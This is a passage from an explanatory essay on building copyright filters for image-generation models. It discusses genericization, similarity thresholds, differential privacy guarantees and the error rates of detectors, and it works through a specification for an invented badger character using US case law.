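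Nobody has a sample of everything people have drawn, so Chiba-Okabe and Su use an image model's own outputs instead. Given $n$ pictures $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the same prompt, the program returns

$$y_{\text{generic}} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j),$$

the picture with the smallest average distance to the others.

Suppose the prompt is "a mustachioed character" and the model draws four men: A in a waistcoat, B in a bowler hat, C in a flat cap, and D, who looks like Mario. The distances in this table are made up.

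| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (waistcoat) | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| B (bowler hat) | 0.20 | – | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| C (flat cap) | 0.30 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 | **0.35** |
| D (like Mario) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | – | 0.60 |

The program returns C and discards D, the Mario lookalike, without being told who Mario is. But D still affects the choice. Without D, the averages would be 0.25 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.28 for C, and the program would return B. Including D therefore changes the result from the man least like Mario among these three to the one most like him. This effect shrinks as the number of pictures grows.

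Chiba-Okabe and Su used the image model SDXL to generate 10,000 pictures from a detailed description of Mario's looks and clothes that left out his name. They kept the most ordinary picture from each group of 40. This discarded all five of the pictures most similar to Mario, which had features such as his large round eyes and the emblem on his cap.

### What genericization assumes about originality

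The method is consistent with the legal rule that ordinary expression gets little protection, but the law does not define originality as distance from the average. Even a plain drawing of a mouse can be original enough for copyright under the Supreme Court's low standard. Returning an ordinary picture therefore lowers the risk of infringement but does not rule out copying.

The score also depends on how specific the description is. Mario is far from the average "mustachioed character" but much closer to the average plump, moustached man in a red hat, red shirt, blue overalls and white gloves, so his estimated originality fell in the experiment as the description became more specific. The lawyers in the Batmobile case also argued over how generally to describe the car. Here the user chooses the level of detail by typing a prompt, usually without knowing it.

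The method fails when the model's typical output is the protected character. Suppose a prompt for "an Italian plumber" produces three Marios, each 0.10 from the other two, and one unfamiliar man who is 0.60 from all of them. Each Mario's average distance from the other images is about 0.27, and the unfamiliar man's is 0.60, so the program returns a Mario and discards the only safe picture.

Chiba-Okabe and Su found that the prompt "an Italian plumber" distorts the measure. Under that prompt, Mario's estimated originality was lower than that of SDXL's typical output. By this measure, Mario has become the stock Italian plumber, though a court would be unlikely to agree.

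To reduce the problem, they combined genericization with the prompt rewriting and negative prompts described in the previous sections. Their system, PREGen, writes 20 variations of the user's request, draws a picture for each and returns the most ordinary. They tested it with CopyCat's 50 characters and a similar recognisability judge:

| User's prompt | Characters recognised: no countermeasure | Rewriting and a negative prompt | PREGen |
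|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 28.0–41.3 | 1.3–6.7 | 0.3–3.3 |
| Description of about 50 words | 13.3–13.7 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.0–1.0 |

The ranges cover three image models. PREGen generates 20 images for each one it returns, and it depends on another program to supply the character's name for the negative prompt. This dependence removes the main advantage of genericization, which is that it works without a list of characters.

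PREGen's pictures also match users' requests less closely. When the prompt was a description, SDXL's pictures matched it with an average score of 0.66 under rewriting and 0.61 under PREGen. This loss is hard to avoid because PREGen discards unusual pictures, even when a user asks for an unusual new superhero. Chiba-Okabe and Su also warn that returning the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes about people.

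### Where the threshold comes from

CopyJudge and many simpler programs classify an image as infringing when its similarity score exceeds a threshold, so their results depend heavily on how the threshold was chosen. Liu and colleagues tried different thresholds for each method and kept the one that best balanced missed infringements against false alarms. They don't mention using separate data to choose the thresholds. If they used the test images, the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

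*AMCR* gives no number. Yin and colleagues write that infringement has occurred if the score exceeds "a specified threshold" $\tau$, but they don't specify it. Their contribution is a way to find partial copying, such as a logo in a corner, which hardly affects a comparison of whole pictures. The program finds the regions most strongly linked to words in the prompt, summarises them as a code $g$, and compares $g$ with the codes $u_1, \dots, u_J$ of small patches of the protected picture:

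$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{j=1}^{J}\exp\big(\beta\cos(g, u_j)\big).$$

When $\beta$ is large, the score depends mostly on the most similar patch, which makes sense for finding a logo. But the score also rises with the number of patches. If every patch has a similarity of 0.5 and $\beta$ is 10, the score is 0.89 with 49 patches and 1.03 with 196. A threshold chosen for one number of patches therefore doesn't carry over to another, even for the same two pictures.

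*On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) also compares regions, and treats a CLIP similarity above 0.85 as substantial similarity. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, learned a threshold of 0.77 from 40% of their own videos. The threshold correctly classified 138 of 139 infringing videos and all 112 clean ones. However, they made the infringing videos by feeding pictures of protected characters into a generator, and the clean ones by asking another generator for different characters. The scores of the two groups hardly overlap, so several thresholds would have worked about as well. The result doesn't show where to set the threshold for a partial likeness, and Chowdhury and Tonmoy call the output a screening signal for human or legal review.

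*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests whether a whole body of machine-generated pictures is distinctive, rather than comparing single pairs. It uses pretrained CLIP embeddings because it would be unrealistic to expect courts to train a new model for every dispute. A filter has to judge one picture at a time, but its developer could measure the similarity between pairs of works that different artists made independently in the same style, then set a threshold that few of those pairs exceed. This makes some legal sense, because similarity that often arises without copying is weak evidence of copying. But it doesn't determine how much copying is too much, and someone still has to decide what share of independent pairs may exceed the threshold.

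A developer could also derive a threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. If releasing an infringing picture is nine times as costly as blocking a lawful one, the developer should block a picture when the probability of infringement exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%.$$

This requires a score that represents a probability. CopyJudge's score of 0.37 for the two green figures doesn't mean that 37 courts in 100 would find infringement, and nobody has tested how the score relates to court rulings.

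Copyright protection ranges from thin to thick, so using a single threshold for every work also fits the law poorly. A better program would lower the threshold for more distinctive works. Chiba-Okabe and Su's originality score might help set it, provided the description doesn't have the same problem as "an Italian plumber".

### Leaving substantial similarity undefined

Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* takes substantial similarity as given rather than defining it mathematically, and Cohen thinks a precise definition may be impossible. Readers may take the set of works similar to a work $c$ to be those that meet the true legal standard or those that a typical judge or jury would consider similar. The paper's results hold even if the set contains only $c$ itself.

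This is possible because of a property of differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the model. Compare a model trained with the work $c$ to one trained without it. For every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr_{\text{with } c}(E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr_{\text{without } c}(E) + \delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are settings of the training method. Whatever a court considers similar to $c$ is one such set, so the limit applies to it without anyone having to describe it. With $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, training on $c$ can multiply a user's chance of producing something too similar by at most about 2.7, plus $\delta$.

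This guarantee is of little use for famous characters, because it requires a dataset in which no more than one item derives from any given copyrighted work, and Mario appears in many pictures. Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build such a dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. Building even a small one requires deciding which items derive from the same work, which again depends on legal standards.

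The guarantee also can't be used to judge a particular picture. Cohen writes that users have no feasible, general way to tell with confidence whether a given output infringes.

Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran that formal guarantees of this kind fit copyright badly. They are too strict when they restrict ideas, public-domain works and fair uses, and can be too lenient when protected expression appears in many training items. Cohen argues that one has to choose how to err because no formula captures the whole law, and prefers rules that are too strict. That choice makes sense for a proof that a user is safe, but a filter that errs the same way would refuse many lawful requests.

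Scheffler, Tromer and Varia did propose a formal definition of similarity in 2022, based on the complexity of works, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce them. A more modest reply to Cohen is that a filter doesn't need a formal definition. If similarity means the opinion of a typical judge or jury, a program only has to predict that opinion, and researchers can measure how accurately it does.

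### Programs, lawyers and juries

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare an image program's assessments with those of judges, juries or copyright lawyers on the same pictures. The closest recent work concerns text. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built a set of language-model judges based on European copyright law. Separate judges assess features such as characters, plot and narrative voice, and others check for parody, quotation and stock elements. The parody check is an improvement on *CopyJudge*, which has none. But Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still have to validate how the scores relate to infringement.

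A comparison would also need a set of correct answers. Court rulings are a biased sample, since clear cases often settle. Courts are also reluctant to rule early when a work mixes protected and unprotected elements. Naraghi reports in *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* that one court called this a fact-intensive question unsuited to the start of a case. In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, the blog Musicologize asks of a study that matched algorithms to verdicts about songs, "Are the verdicts right by definition?" If some verdicts are mistaken, a program that reproduced them all would reproduce those mistakes.

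Researchers could instead show pairs of pictures to several mock juries and record how often they agree, but the answers would depend on what the jurors know. University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster in which people saw identical works, but some were told that a human designer had made them and others that an AI system had. Those who believed AI had made the works were more likely to find substantial similarity and to rule that the work infringed. A program that compares only the two pictures would return the same result in both cases, so it couldn't match the judgments of both groups.

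## Writing a boundary for one character: a worked example

None of these programs supplies a boundary by itself, so a developer has to write one. This example uses Skerry, an invented badger who keeps a lighthouse. He talks, gives orders and loses his temper, so he has the conceptual qualities that the Ninth Circuit found missing in Eleanor. An imaginary American studio owns him, and its employees have made three works about him.

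| Attribute | Picture book, 2010 | Animated film, 2016 | Video game, 2022 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badger that walks upright | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stock |
| Yellow oilskin coat and hat | Yes | Yes | No, a diving suit | Stock |
| Brass lantern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stock |
| Face stripes that run sideways, like the bands on a lighthouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Distinctive |
| Whelk shell in place of the left ear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Distinctive |
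| Tail of knotted rope | No, an ordinary tail | Yes | Yes | Distinctive |

### From six attributes to a specification

The procedure based on the Batmobile decision, the Ninth Circuit's *DC Comics v. Mark Towle* (2015), starts with the traits that persist. Four of Skerry's attributes appear in all three works. The oilskins and the rope tail would not count under the strict reading that the court applied to Eleanor, but they might under Ikuta's "almost always". The choice of reading hardly affects whether Skerry qualifies, because the stripes and the shell appear throughout. It would matter a lot if the studio had redrawn his face for the game.

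The next step removes stock traits. Kernodle gave the older scholar, the loyal friend and the military leader as examples of stereotypes that fail the test, and a lighthouse keeper dressed for bad weather surely belongs with them. Clothed badgers are also common in children's books. A badger lighthouse keeper in oilskins with a lantern is more specific, and a reviewer could reasonably call that combination distinctive, but the specification below treats it as free.

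1. Name: Skerry. The developer uses it to collect examples and to check prompts, but it doesn't decide whether a picture shows him.
2. Reference pictures: several from each work, including the diving suit.
3. Distinctive attributes: the sideways stripes, the shell ear and, from 2016, the rope tail.
4. Free attributes: upright badgers, yellow oilskins and lanterns.
5. Rule for combinations: one of those tested below.
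6. Permitted neighbours: a badger with ordinary stripes in oilskins, a human lighthouse keeper, an otter in a sailor's hat, a mermaid decorated with shells.
7. Dates: in the United States, what the book introduced becomes free on 1 January 2106, and what the film added on 1 January 2112.
8. Countries: the United States first, with a separate entry for each other country.
9. Exceptions: parody, and uses that the studio has licensed.
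10. Errors and revision: a maximum rate for each kind of error, and a named person who reviews the document every January.

The sixth field does the same job as *SELECT*'s retention set, but it describes pictures instead of listing names. The dates assume the 95-year US term for works made by a company's employees, and they depend on when each work was published, regardless of when its story is set. Posner pointed out that a later work can show a character when he was younger, and that a Holmes story Conan Doyle published in 1927 is set in 1896. Even if the film were about Skerry's youth, the rope tail would still date from 2016. The British entry has to stay open because the term there depends on when the authors die.

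### Three rules and six pictures

The first rule blocks any picture with at least one distinctive attribute. The second blocks any picture with at least four of the six attributes. The third blocks a picture if at least half of a panel name Skerry when asked which character, if any, it shows. The panel members all know some of the works in which Skerry appears, and a program would have to predict their answer. The percentages are invented, and bold type marks results that would be hard to defend.

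| Picture | Attributes visible | Any distinctive attribute | Four of six | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Skerry at an office desk in a grey suit, with his tail hidden | 3 (badger, stripes, shell) | Block | **Pass** | Block (85%) |
| B. A mermaid with a whelk shell for her left ear | 1 (shell) | **Block** | Pass | Pass (5%) |
| C. An ordinary badger in oilskins with a lantern, at a lighthouse door | 3 (all stock) | Pass | Pass | **Block** (55%) |
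| D. A photograph of a soft toy badger in oilskins with a lantern and a rope tail | 4 (3 stock, tail) | **Block** | **Block** | Pass (40%) |
| E. A near-copy of a picture from the game, with Skerry's head hidden by a diving helmet | 2 (lantern, tail) | Block | **Pass** | **Pass** (30%) |
| F. A parody of the picture book, with Skerry asleep beside an empty bottle as ships run aground | 6 | **Block** | **Block** | **Block** (95%) |

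The first rule goes wrong because an attribute that is distinctive on a badger may be ordinary on another character. Shells are ordinary on mermaids, and toymakers often make tails from rope or string.

Counting attributes fails on picture A, where different clothes put Skerry below the limit although his face is unchanged. The count also depends on how the developer divides the list. If the coat and hat were separate entries, picture C would have four of the seven attributes, and a rule that still required four would block it even though the picture is the same.

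Only the viewers' rule blocks picture C, probably because the lighthouse in the background makes people think of Skerry. Judge Newman's objection to the Superman survey applies here, since a picture can remind people of a character without copying anything protected. The wording of the question matters too. The automatic judge that He and colleagues used agreed with people less often when the question named a character. Picture E gets through because most of the panel know the book or the film and have never seen the diving suit.

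All three rules block the parody, as any test based on likeness would, but whether a parody is lawful also depends on how it is used. Honda claimed that its advertisement was a parody of action films, but Kenyon rejected the defence, partly because courts give parody less latitude when it advertises a product. Picture F might therefore be lawful in a magazine but unlawful on a whisky poster.

A better rule for Skerry would block a picture that has at least two distinctive attributes or nearly matches a reference picture. This rule blocks A and E and passes B, C and D, which leaves only the parody for a separate policy. But it was written after the six pictures, so its success on them proves little. The developer would still need to set a threshold for "nearly matches" and test the rule on new pictures chosen by someone else.

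### How many flags would be right

As with CopyCat's prompt detector, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if the character is rare. If a share $\pi$ of all pictures show Skerry, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a service makes 1,000,000 pictures and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, show Skerry. A detector that catches 95% of these finds 950 and misses 50. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, it produces 9,990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its flags are right. If it flags 0.1% of them instead, it produces 999 false alarms, and about 49% of its flags are right. At 30 seconds a picture, a reviewer would need about 91 hours to check the flags in the first case and 16 in the second.

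A developer can't easily prove that a rate is this low. Chowdhury and Tonmoy's video detector flagged none of 112 clean videos, but at 95% confidence its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%. The videos also weren't fully independent, because the dataset has five for each invented concept. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 independent clean pictures with no false alarms.

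For lookalikes, even 1% may be far too optimistic. The detector that Hoag and colleagues used had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of cases found) of 71.3%. These figures imply that it found about 86% of the pictures labelled as showing the intended character, celebrity or logo and flagged about 48% of the others, though some of those flags may have been correct.

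*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* tested older models on 200 pictures for each of five characters, including deliberate lookalikes. Claude 3.5 flagged every genuine Spider-Man, but only 42% of the pictures it flagged were genuine. About 41% of the Spider-Man test pictures were genuine, so it must have flagged nearly all the lookalikes. Given examples first, it still flagged a little over half of the lookalikes.

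A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate among lookalikes. Suppose 20,000 of the million pictures are lookalikes, such as other badgers and people in oilskins, and a detector wrongly flags 48% of them but raises no other false alarms. Those 9,600 false alarms give an overall rate of just under 1%, yet someone who wants an original badger in a raincoat would be refused almost half the time. The specification should therefore set a separate limit on false alarms for permitted lookalikes.

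### What the cases decided

The legal cases differ on several points that the specification has to cover.

| Case | Did the name matter? | Could the appearance change? | Were parts alone enough? | Who judged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batmobile | It helped | Yes, if other traits persisted | Not decided, since Towle admitted copying the designs | Judges |
| Eleanor as a character | No, it was too common | Yes in principle, but too little else persisted | Not reached | Judges |
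| Eleanor under the settlement | No, the contract used it in several senses | Not relevant | Yes, either of two listed parts | Judges |
| Moodsters | The names changed in every version | Yes in principle, but too little else persisted | No, a colour and an emotion were too little | Judges, before any trial |
| Bond and Honda | No, the advertisement never used it | Yes, between actors | The judge relied on a combination | A judge, who predicted a jury's view |
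| Sherlock Holmes | Not at issue | Yes, with a separate date for each addition | Late additions had their own protection | Judges |

A name helps most when it is unusual and stays the same. *9th Circuit Re-Addresses Copyrightability of Graphically-Depicted Characters in Lawsuit Against Disney* reports that the Moodsters were first called Oolvia, Zip, Sniff, Roary and Shake, then got new names in each later version. The Fashion Law's *Can a Car Be a Copyrightable Character?* (2025) concludes from Eleanor that naming something or marketing it as iconic doesn't guarantee protection. In a licence, however, a name can be enough. DC's 1979 film agreement identified the car as "that certain conveyance known as the 'Batmobile'", which both sides presumably understood without a list of features.

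The last column matters because judges explain their decisions and juries usually don't. Towle wanted a jury to decide whether the Batmobile had consistent and unique traits. The Ninth Circuit refused because nobody disputed the facts about the car. In the Honda case, a jury would have compared the overall impressions of the two works. A developer can therefore find published reasoning about which of Skerry's attributes are protectable, but much less about how many of them a picture may share.

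| Field | What the law supplies | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | It isn't protected by copyright but can be evidence | Whether to block it in prompts |
| Reference pictures | In the Ninth Circuit, every version counts towards protection | How many to collect, and how close a match has to be |
| Distinctive and free attributes | Ideas and stock traits are free | The wording of each attribute and the exceptions allowed |
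| Rule for combinations | The standard of substantial similarity | The rule itself |
| Permitted neighbours | Nobody owns a genre | The test pictures |
| Dates | Nearly everything, once the facts of publication are known | Keeping the records |
| Countries | Each country's own rules | Which rules apply to a request |
| Exceptions | Fair use in the United States, other exceptions elsewhere | What to do when the user's purpose is unknown |
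| Errors and revision | Nothing | Both error rates, the reviewer and the timetable |

Courts sometimes settle a boundary before anyone has infringed. Posner ruled on Klinger's anthology before it was finished, because the dispute was only about which parts of Holmes were free to use. Deciding whether the book infringed would have required reading it. In the Eleanor case, Kernodle told the trial court to issue a declaration for Shelby and suggested it say that the GT500CR doesn't infringe Halicki's copyright interests in Eleanor.

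But a developer can't ask a judge to approve Skerry's specification. Posner explained that federal courts may not give legal advice, and that Klinger had a real dispute only because the estate had threatened to keep his book out of shops. Until the studio makes a similar threat, the developer has to rely on lawyers' opinions.

### A margin wider than the law requires

Because the legal line is uncertain, the developer might block more than the law requires, for example by adding every badger in seafaring clothes to the erase set. Posner's opinion gives one reason to do so. In the United States, a court can award up to $30,000 for each work infringed without proof of actual loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Refusing a picture usually has no worse consequence for the developer than an annoyed user.

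However, these awards are for each work infringed, so 50 missed pictures of Skerry don't lead to 50 awards. Catching 40 of them would make a lawsuit less likely but might not reduce the award much if the studio sued over the other ten. The studio could instead claim its actual losses, which might rise with the number of pictures.

The wider rule also blocks many more lawful pictures. Suppose, again for illustration, that it raises the share of Skerry pictures caught from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The filter then catches 990 pictures of Skerry instead of 950 and blocks 29,970 lawful pictures instead of 9,990. That is about 500 more lawful pictures blocked for each additional picture of Skerry caught.

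Users have little protection when a filter refuses their original work. When Kenyon ordered Honda to stop showing its advertisement, he required MGM and Danjaq to post a $6 million bond. Courts demand such bonds so that the defendant can recover losses if the order was wrong. A user whose original badger the filter refuses gets no such compensation. Posner also warned that a smaller public domain makes new work more expensive, because authors need permission for more of what they use. A wide filter has a similar effect on people who depend on the service, even though the law leaves the public domain unchanged.

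Putting the margin into the model makes the problem worse, because erasing a concept also damages neighbouring concepts, as in *SELECT*'s experiments. If the developer erased all badgers in seafaring clothes, the model would probably also get worse at generating otters in raincoats, which the developer didn't mean to erase.

The developer could instead block pictures under the narrow rule and use the wide rule only to choose pictures for human review. In the example, this would add about 20,000 pictures to the review queue for every million generated. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours.
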